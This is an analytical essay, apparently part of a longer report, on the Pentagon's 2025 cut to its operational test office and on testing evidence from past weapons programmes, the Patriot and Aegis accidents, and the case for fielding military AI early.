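On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

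That is about 80% of the office's budget, which CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put at roughly $377 million. Salaries account for little of the saving, since 96 civilian posts would cost only $24 million even at $250,000 each. Much of the budget went to outside experts, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also managed the department's test data. In an August 2026 letter, two members of Congress who opposed the cut complained that the department had still not produced an analysis to justify it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

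Published counts of the office's earlier civilian staff range from 82 to 126. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. At the time of Hegseth's order, a defence official counted 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Nobody has publicly explained the difference between GAO's 106 civilians and the official's 82, but GAO's figure may include civilians on loan from the military services, whom the order sent back. The order removed 76% of the authorised civilian posts in GAO's count, or about half of the people in the official's count.

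A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had less capacity to oversee tests, even though its civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, said they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

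The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. In a letter, critics in Congress instead counted 251 programmes and 94 removals, which would leave 157 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). By GAO's figures, the office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the order and almost four afterwards, so the shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff.

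A programme that leaves the list may still be tested, because the military services run the tests and write the first evaluations, as a former senior official pointed out in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The official thought the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe and would have worried more about a change in testing standards. But William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Air Force's own test centre might lack the influence to get a fault fixed. In the same article, Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, called the office valuable but burdensome and said that scaling it back might make some sense.

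GAO's evidence does not settle this disagreement. The auditors described a greater risk of "undocumented operational shortfalls" but no case where a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cut. They also relied heavily on the remaining staff, who have an interest in getting colleagues back. But a year is a short time for such a fault to be discovered, and an audit would not find a fault that nobody had documented.

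By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a department access card to see them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because software can combine small facts from many years of reports. But the reports were also the main public evidence on whether test results became worse, or only scarcer, after the cut, and outsiders will now find that harder to judge.

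### Effects on AI programmes

GAO did not separately measure the reorganisation's effect on AI programmes. The change most relevant to these programmes was the abolition of the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In 2023 the office's chief learning and AI officer, Alexander, presented its plans for testing AI-enabled systems. Public accounts of the reorganisation do not explain who took over that work.

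The losses in the remaining areas were uneven, as GAO's figures for authorised civilian posts show:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
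| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126, and GAO does not account for the other 37 posts. They may have belonged to abolished directorates, including the one for emerging technologies. The cyber team is nearly back to its former size, while the land team is at about a quarter. If the reconnaissance drone belonged to the Army, its cyber tests might receive closer attention than its tests against netting and decoys.

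In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office (DOT&E) described some of the skills it lacks. It wrote that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis. It also wanted fully staffed cyber red teams, and test teams that understand how machine learning can help attackers and defenders. It planned to study which kinds of expertise the recent cuts had removed. Government offices often ask for more staff, so the request is weak evidence that any test has suffered.

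How the Pentagon buys AI may matter as much as the number of testers. The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for prototypes and for weapons that a service wants to field within a few years. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests required by law. GAO reported this concern but did not identify a programme that had done so. There is no public count of how many of the 110 programmes depend on an AI model.

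Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, interpreted the staff cut as a signal for faster adoption without the rigorous checks in use since the 1980s, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Her interpretation is plausible because Hegseth gave speed as a reason for the order. However, orders to move faster have not always sped up the work. The department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on their status, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

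A second GAO audit, published in October 2026, dealt directly with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because staff were busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI.

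This audit shows that people and procedures were missing, which auditors are best placed to find, but not that any AI-enabled system performed badly as a result. Some of the unfinished efforts might be documents nobody needs, and completing an effort might not change how systems are tested.

### Whether the rules bring testers in early

In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices it considers essential to developing products quickly: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies were "not fully consistent" with these practices, and GAO made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Senator Warren claimed in a letter of August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

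The audit supports both staged development and early testing, but only indirectly, because GAO takes its leading practices from successful companies. Unsuccessful companies may also have tested early and often, and a company can usually recall a faulty product more easily than an army can recall a weapon during a war. None of the four practices requires a red team, so a programme could satisfy GAO by inviting testers to the first design meeting without ever asking them to attack the model.

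Better records would allow a stronger test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Records of dates and effort, such as the week testers found a fault and the hours engineers spent on it, would be useful for such a test.

### Weapons built before their tests ended

The F-35 fighter is the best-known American example of concurrency. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, a few months after the first prototype flew, and developmental flight tests continued until 2018. Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said in 2012 that starting production so early had been "acquisition malpractice".

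In 2013 GAO reported that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 F-35s for $57.8 billion before flight tests ended. The programme office expected to spend about $1.7 billion reworking aircraft from the first ten production lots to correct faults found in testing. In 2010, for example, a bulkhead cracked during a ground test that simulated years of wear. If the two figures cover roughly the same aircraft, the rework came to about $6 million each, or 3% of the purchase price.

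An air force that urgently needed aircraft might accept a 3% surcharge. But the estimate leaves out the training and missions that units lost while their aircraft were in the workshop. It also doesn't separate the effect of concurrency from that of poor design. The bulkhead would have needed redesigning even if no production aircraft had existed, and concurrency added the cost of repairing the aircraft already built.

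The law that requires an operational test before full-rate production did not prevent this. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered about 1,000 aircraft under what was officially low-rate production.

The US Missile Defense Agency began installing a new version of its ground-based interceptor before testing that version in flight. The interceptor is meant to destroy a long-range missile's warhead in space. The new version failed both of its flight tests in 2010. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of demonstrating it in flight had grown from $236 million to about $1 billion. The agency also had to halt deliveries and plan repairs to interceptors it had already received. The new version first hit a target in June 2014.

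The increase of about $764 million is more than twice the yearly saving that Hegseth expected from cutting the operational test office. The office existed throughout both programmes, though, and officials still bought weapons that had not finished testing. Independent testers can tell Congress about a fault, but that helps little if the government has decided that it cannot wait. With the interceptor, officials wanted some defence against North Korea quickly, and GAO's figures don't include the value of having an imperfect one in the meantime.

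Broader totals are even less useful as evidence on concurrency. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes had wasted billions since 1990, often without delivering a usable capability. But programmes can also waste money through changed requirements, immature technology or optimistic budgets, and the total does not separate these causes from building too early.

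### How far hardware costs carry over to software

The F-35's rework bill is a poor guide to the cost of correcting a model. A hardware refit costs more with every unit built. If fitting a better camera to a reconnaissance drone costs $2,000 more in a workshop than on the production line, an army with 500 drones pays an extra $1 million. But engineers can copy a corrected classifier to 500 drones for little more than it costs to copy it to five. Most of the money goes on collecting new data, retraining the model and repeating the tests, which cost about the same however many drones there are.

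Fixing a software fault becomes more like fixing a hardware fault when it requires new hardware. A classifier that works over snow may need a larger processor or an infrared sensor, and then the army has to refit every drone. Having more units in service also means retraining more people. If 500 crews have learned to trust the old classifier's labels, all of them need to learn where the new one fails.

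Unfinished software later delayed deliveries of finished F-35s. Lockheed Martin began building aircraft with new processors and displays, called Technology Refresh 3, before the software for them was ready. The Pentagon refused to accept these aircraft from July 2023 until July 2024, and the company parked them. When deliveries resumed, the software was good enough for training but not for combat. In 2025 GAO reported that the wider upgrade that depends on this equipment was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late.

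The software was conventional code, and officials have not blamed a learned model for the delay. The case is still relevant to collaborative combat aircraft, whose production also began before the US Air Force had chosen their main mission software. These aircraft may have to wait for that software, even though it will be easy to copy.

### Whether late repairs really cost more

There is only old and disputed evidence for the claim, often made by engineers, that a fault costs 10 or 100 times as much to fix after delivery as during design. If the claim were generally true, it would be a strong argument for testing early.

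Barry Boehm, who also devised the spiral model, gathered much of the early data on the cost of correcting software mistakes late. In the 1970s he combined figures from IBM, GTE, the defence contractor TRW and Safeguard, an American anti-missile programme. He found that on large projects, correcting a mistake in the requirements after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as correcting it while the team was still writing them, compared with closer to five times as much on small projects. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili repeated both figures but added that a good software architecture could reduce the ratio considerably, even for large critical systems.

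Ratios like these usually compare different faults. If engineers catch most simple mistakes in the first month and only the obscure ones survive until delivery, late repairs will cost more on average even if waiting made no individual fault harder to fix. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would need to know what the same fault would have cost to repair earlier, which they cannot observe because each fault is repaired only once.

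In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in newer data from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. The developers had recorded when they introduced and removed each fault and how long the repair took. Faults that had survived several phases of a project did not take consistently or substantially longer to fix than faults removed soon after their introduction. The researchers suggested that the effect might be a relic of older ways of working, or might occur only in certain kinds of project.

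The finding is strong evidence against a universal multiplier, but it doesn't show that delaying fixes to a weapon is harmless. The developers in the study followed the Team Software Process, which emphasises careful records and early reviews, so they may have already removed the faults most likely to become harder to fix later. The records measured developers' time but didn't account for extra weeks on a test range, equipment recalls or injuries. The study also covered conventional software, in which engineers can often correct one line without changing the rest.

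The earlier calculation about the drone shows how much depends on the ratio. It assumed that an early attack exercise had a one in ten chance of finding a weakness that would take one week to fix at that stage. The expected saving, in working days, changes as follows:

| Late repair time compared with early repair time | Expected saving from the early exercise |
|---|---|
| The same | None |
| 5 times | 2 days |
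| 8 times, as assumed earlier | 3.5 days |
| 100 times | 49.5 days |

With Boehm's highest ratio, almost any early exercise would be worthwhile. If Menzies and colleagues' result applied to the drone, an early exercise would save no repair time and would have to be justified by preventing harm or delay.

For a learned model, how much more work a late repair takes than an early one probably depends on what engineers have built on top of the fault. If a simple filter can block the model's mistakes, a late repair may take no more work than an early one. Programmes could measure the difference by recording the time that engineers, testers and operators each spend on every repair. Developers' hours alone would leave out much of the work that a late repair to an AI model takes.

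### Data problems that surface late

Interviews with AI developers more directly support the claim that early gaps compound. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). The interviewees built AI for high-stakes uses such as detecting cancer, predicting landslides and catching poachers.

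The researchers looked for what they called data cascades, chains of events in which an early problem with data causes harm later in a project. They found at least one cascade in the accounts of 92% of the interviewees, and two or more in a single project for 45%. The cascades had several origins:

- 55% of interviewees described systems that failed when they moved from clean training data to the physical world.
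- 43% described developers who made decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field.
- 32% described conflicting incentives, for example when health workers had to collect data on top of their normal duties without extra pay.
- 21% described poor documentation passed between organisations.

Failures caused by physical conditions took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years. Shadows, dust or a slightly moved camera could make new pictures differ from the training pictures. The developers often had no early warning, because their usual measures of accuracy came from data with the same flaws. A drone team could miss such failures in the same way if it trained and tested its detector only on pictures from clean lenses.

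The 92% figure is a share of interviewees, and the researchers chose people who worked in difficult conditions, so it does not show that 92% of military AI projects suffer cascades. The interviewees also explained the failures after they knew how things had turned out. They may have traced a failure to an early shortcut and forgotten similar shortcuts that did no damage. The researchers did not compare matched projects with and without early checks on their data.

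Still, developers described in interviews how a gap in the data became a failure in the field, which a repair-cost ledger cannot show, and many of them described similar steps independently. They also said teams leave such gaps open because employers and conferences reward new models more than careful data collection. A military programme that rewards fast deployment could create the same incentive. Sambasivan and colleagues thought teams could avoid many of the cascades by working on data quality from the start, though they did not test a remedy.

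### The Air Force committee and what followed

The National Academies' 2023 study of Air Force testing is the closest military counterpart to these interviews. Its committee concluded that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that the service name a general or senior civilian to lead the effort. The committee relied mainly on expert judgement and testimony from people doing the work. It could identify missing procedures and skills, but it did not count faults or measure whether programmes with better procedures produced better systems.

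As described earlier, the committee advised putting ordinary cyber defence first but also testing the AI component by attacking it. That order suits attacks that require access to a computer, but a programme that did only the cyber defence work would leave the drone's camera untested.

The Pentagon has since acted on some of the problems the committee identified, through Manual 5000.101, the 2025 guidebooks and DARPA's SABER programme. The public record does not show that the study led to these measures.

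Progress on staffing has been harder to find. According to Bastian, the department still lacked proper guidelines for AI red teams in early 2025, and a few months later Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff. Programme managers in 2026 have a clearer list of attacks to prepare for than they had in 2023, but the office has fewer people to check whether programmes have seriously tested against them.

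## Accident investigations of automated air defence

Patriot, a mobile US Army missile system, and Aegis, which defends US Navy ships, were automated with software that followed human-written rules. Their testers therefore did not face the scattered, unpredictable errors of a trained model. The systems' failures are still useful for judging military AI because investigators studied them in unusual depth, in one case down to single machine instructions. Some of these accidents arose from conditions that nobody seems to have tested, and others from faults that testers had found beforehand but nobody had repaired.

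### The clock at Dhahran

An Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding Dhahran's air base but did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), just as one third is in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and used a number that was too small by about 0.000000095. Each tenth of a second on the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the total after 100 hours:

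100 × 60 × 60 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The computer used this time to aim the radar. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. It then processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. An error in the time moved the gate away from the missile, as GAO calculated:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
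|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large. GAO's distances imply that the Scud was travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

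Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that the rounding error alone could not explain the failure. To follow a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both pulse times are slow by the same tiny fraction, nearly all of the error cancels. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

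But programmers had modified the software several times to handle fast ballistic missiles, and in the process had added a more accurate time conversion. The program needed the new conversion in about six places, but they inserted it in only some. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way, and the full 0.34-second error remained. If Skeel is right, a partial improvement made a harmless error dangerous. This explanation is less certain than the arithmetic, because Skeel does not name his source and GAO does not mention the partial correction.

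Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of damage, but a short one would have missed it because the gate had moved only seven metres after an hour. A test that ran the computer for a day before the first simulated Scud arrived would have exposed the fault. Short tests would have suited Patriot's original job, which was to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe while moving every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced targets more than twice as fast.

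### Two weeks of warning

The Army learned of the fault before the attack. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that managed Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, officials could have calculated that it would reach 50%, the point of failure, after 20 hours. According to GAO, they did not use the data this way because they assumed that other users never ran their batteries for so long.

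They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't specify how long that meant. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, reports that the tapes left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority. They reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. When the attack came, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken no more than 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

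The Dhahran failure is evidence that an untested condition can kill people, and that a warning about running time should say how many hours are safe. A message telling crews to restart the system every few hours would have protected them without new software. The failure is poor evidence that late discovery makes a repair more expensive, because the software correction took at most five days to write and ten to deliver.

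The Americans might also have found the fault themselves if they had recorded how their batteries performed. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach the portable recorders that the Israelis used because they feared these could shut the system down.

Even with a correct clock, the Patriot battery might not have protected the barracks. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long public dispute about how well Patriot had worked against Scuds.

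### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

Three friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

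*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts these incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements. But Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident. It fired on nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. However, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi missiles clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. The board identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked very badly, batteries had poor links to other radars, and crews operated a largely automatic system they had learned to trust.

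All three weaknesses contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004). Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent.

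The battery then sent an encrypted electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted system could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the air traffic. The inquiry thought this isolation might also explain the missing codes, in which case the late shipment removed two seemingly independent safeguards.

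The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### How a precaution led to another shooting

The F/A-18 was lost partly because of a precaution adopted after the Tornado incident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes what happened. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

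Interference between radars then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F/A-18.

The precaution made sense by itself, and so did automatic mode as a defence against ballistic missiles, but combining them was dangerous. Commanders had introduced the new procedure within days, during a war, and no public account mentions a rehearsal. A short exercise with simulated launchers could have shown the officer what his order would do.

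### What Patriot had gained since 1984

By 2003 the Army had been adding functions to Patriot for almost two decades. Hawley, Ding and the official inquiries describe these additions and the conditions they met in Iraq:

| Function or procedure | When it was introduced | What it met in 2003 | Earlier test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic firing | First version, fielded in 1984 | Airspace crowded with friendly aircraft | Early studies judged it unsuitable against ordinary air threats |
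| Defence against ballistic missiles | Upgrades from 1988 | False tracks caused by nearby radars | None reported for this combination |
| Recognition of anti-radiation missiles | Date not given | A descending aircraft with failed identification equipment | Operational testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for such missiles |
| Interceptor with its own seeker | New at the time of the war | A false track with a real aircraft nearby | None reported for this combination |
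| Launchers on standby | After the loss of the Tornado | Batteries still in automatic mode | None reported |

This history counts against a simple version of the argument for stages. The Army released Patriot's functions over many years, as an incremental programme would, but new functions changed the way units used old ones. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it. Ballistic missiles later left operators too little time to manage each engagement themselves, so automatic mode became essential. An incremental programme that tests only the newest function would miss such a change in the use of an older one.

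Some of the most serious problems were already known from testing and training. The Defense Science Board noted that friendly identification had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to Ding, operational testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. More testing would only have reported the same faults again, since nobody had the authority and money to act on the findings.

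Random testing would also have been a slow way to measure the danger. By the rule of three described earlier, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake to show that Patriot wrongly shot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000. A red team could have worked much faster by switching off an aircraft's identification equipment, cutting the battery's link to headquarters, and flying the aircraft on a descending path towards the radar with the launchers disabled.

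After the war, the operational test office (DOT&E) moved some way towards such tests. In 2005 it wrote that judging a Patriot battalion required simulators that could present it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E reported that a user test of a later software version ended in January 2013 with a regression test. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no figures, but this is a good reason to include unscripted opponents in a test.

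### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 was almost the reverse of the Patriot shootings. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the official investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain and crew had been under severe stress.

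More testing of the machine alone would probably not have prevented this, because the altitude Aegis reported matched the aircraft's true altitude. The design may still have contributed. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The system did not have one, so operators in combat had to work this out themselves by subtracting altitudes taken at different times.

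A later reconstruction suggests another possible cause. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another American ship, then reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Testers could have found this fault only by having ships share tracks while their crews used the track numbers under pressure.

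GAO criticised the Navy's pre-accident tests in a report that appeared three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews completed by March 1988. According to Ding, GAO found that crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threats. A crew that knows when an attack is coming does not have to decide whether an unknown aircraft is an airliner. Even a much better exercise could not have fully reproduced the fear of battle, but it might have shown how often crews misread altitude when busy.

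Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected the Pentagon's response to include changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Keeping a human in control is an incomplete remedy, because the two systems failed in opposite ways. Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The crew of the Vincennes already had control and misread correct data. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a fast automatic system, because they cannot stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. Tests therefore have to cover the crew and the machine together.

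### Whether the errors compounded

These accidents illustrate feedback more clearly than the other three mechanisms of compounding described earlier. Hawley reports anecdotes of several close calls in 1991, when Patriot in automatic mode nearly fired on friendly aircraft. He argues that the Army left the war with too much confidence in the mode because no aircraft was lost. It then reduced crew experience and training. The harmless errors of 1991 may therefore have helped to create the habits that caused harm in the next war.

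The main weakness of this account is its heavy reliance on one insider. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and he has an interest in showing that he was right. The British and American inquiries confirm that crews had learned to trust the system, but not how that trust developed.

The clock error at Dhahran grew in proportion to the system's running time. It propagated from the clock to the range gate and had no visible effect until it crossed a limit. Such an error is easy to overlook because every test below the limit succeeds.

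### Hindsight and the gaps that did no harm

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. An investigator told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003, but Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error but not their number or timing. Documents written before an accident, such as the Israeli data of 11 February and GAO's interviews about Aegis, are better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced them.

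Inquiries also tend to find causes in the areas they examine. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the official report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He argues that military boards avoid examining procurement decisions. He attributes the accident to the waterfall method of software development, which he says let users comment only when it was too late to change the design. But he also describes that method as typical of military software, so most accidents involving military software would involve the waterfall method even if it did not make accidents more likely.

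Ding also tests his explanation on a successful case. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software that its Kessel Run team had developed in short cycles with users. When the program struggled with the number of flights, the team made several repairs within 12 hours. This supports the idea that close contact with users speeds up repairs. But it was one mission, as Ding acknowledges, and scheduling flights is very different from identifying an aircraft in a minute.

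The largest limitation is still that there is no record of testing gaps that did no harm. If a force has 1,000 untested conditions in its systems and one of them causes a disaster, investigators may reasonably conclude that testing would have prevented it, but their inquiry will not reveal the other 999.

Air defence errors that cause no harm are poorly documented. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, said that crews saw missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles, according to *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). Most of those errors evidently led to no launch, but nobody has published a count. If batteries logged every friendly aircraft they classified as a missile, whether or not anyone fired, an army could estimate how many such errors occur for each aircraft shot down.

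## Wartime use and the case for fielding early

Officials who want AI-enabled systems in service sooner rely on wartime experience, above all Ukraine's drones and Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They do so because war involves thousands of uses against a real enemy, including many that go well, whereas accident investigators start from a disaster and trial organisers choose their own conditions.

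### The argument for early fielding

In his January 2026 strategy memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He did not estimate either danger. The usual argument for his ranking is that opponents adapt fast, realistic data come only from actual use, users find faults that testers miss, and delay leads to deaths.

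The best-known figures on how fast opponents adapt come from Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell that does not use machine learning. It hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, according to written testimony to Congress in 2024 by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming, it hit them 6% of the time. John Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects the same of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warned that a model without regular updates in a conflict will "go stale" and may become worse than no AI.

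This is a better argument for updating quickly than for skipping the first test. Jamming was a known threat, and testers could have measured its effect on the shell before the war. An enemy also adapts only to weapons it encounters, so fielding a weak version early gives the enemy time to study it and perhaps a captured copy to practise on.

The premise about data has solid support. The missile-recognition program and Maven's results in snow, both described earlier, show how far performance can fall outside familiar conditions, and combat adds smoke, damage and camouflage that a test range can only imitate. Stanley (2026) argued in *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that no private company can replicate the Pentagon's operational data. But wartime images become training data only when someone labels them correctly, and nobody may ever learn what a distant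 building contained. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry also report, in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors do not secure the rights to do so. A force in that position takes the risk of early use without getting the data meant to justify it.

Project Maven is an example of users exposing a fault that testers might miss. By Stanley's account, it began in 2017 with one function, spotting objects in drone video that analysts had been watching for sixteen hours a day. The models could find the objects, but the analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint slides, so better detection alone did not help them much. The team then placed engineers beside the analysts and built the software around their work. Stanley runs the office responsible for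 Maven, but his account is plausible, and a test of the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

However, engineers can sit beside users during an exercise as well as during a war. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, speaking at the same event as Shanahan, urged programmes to involve operators early in development rather than wait for operational tests. Doing so would bring much of the benefit without putting an unproven system into combat.

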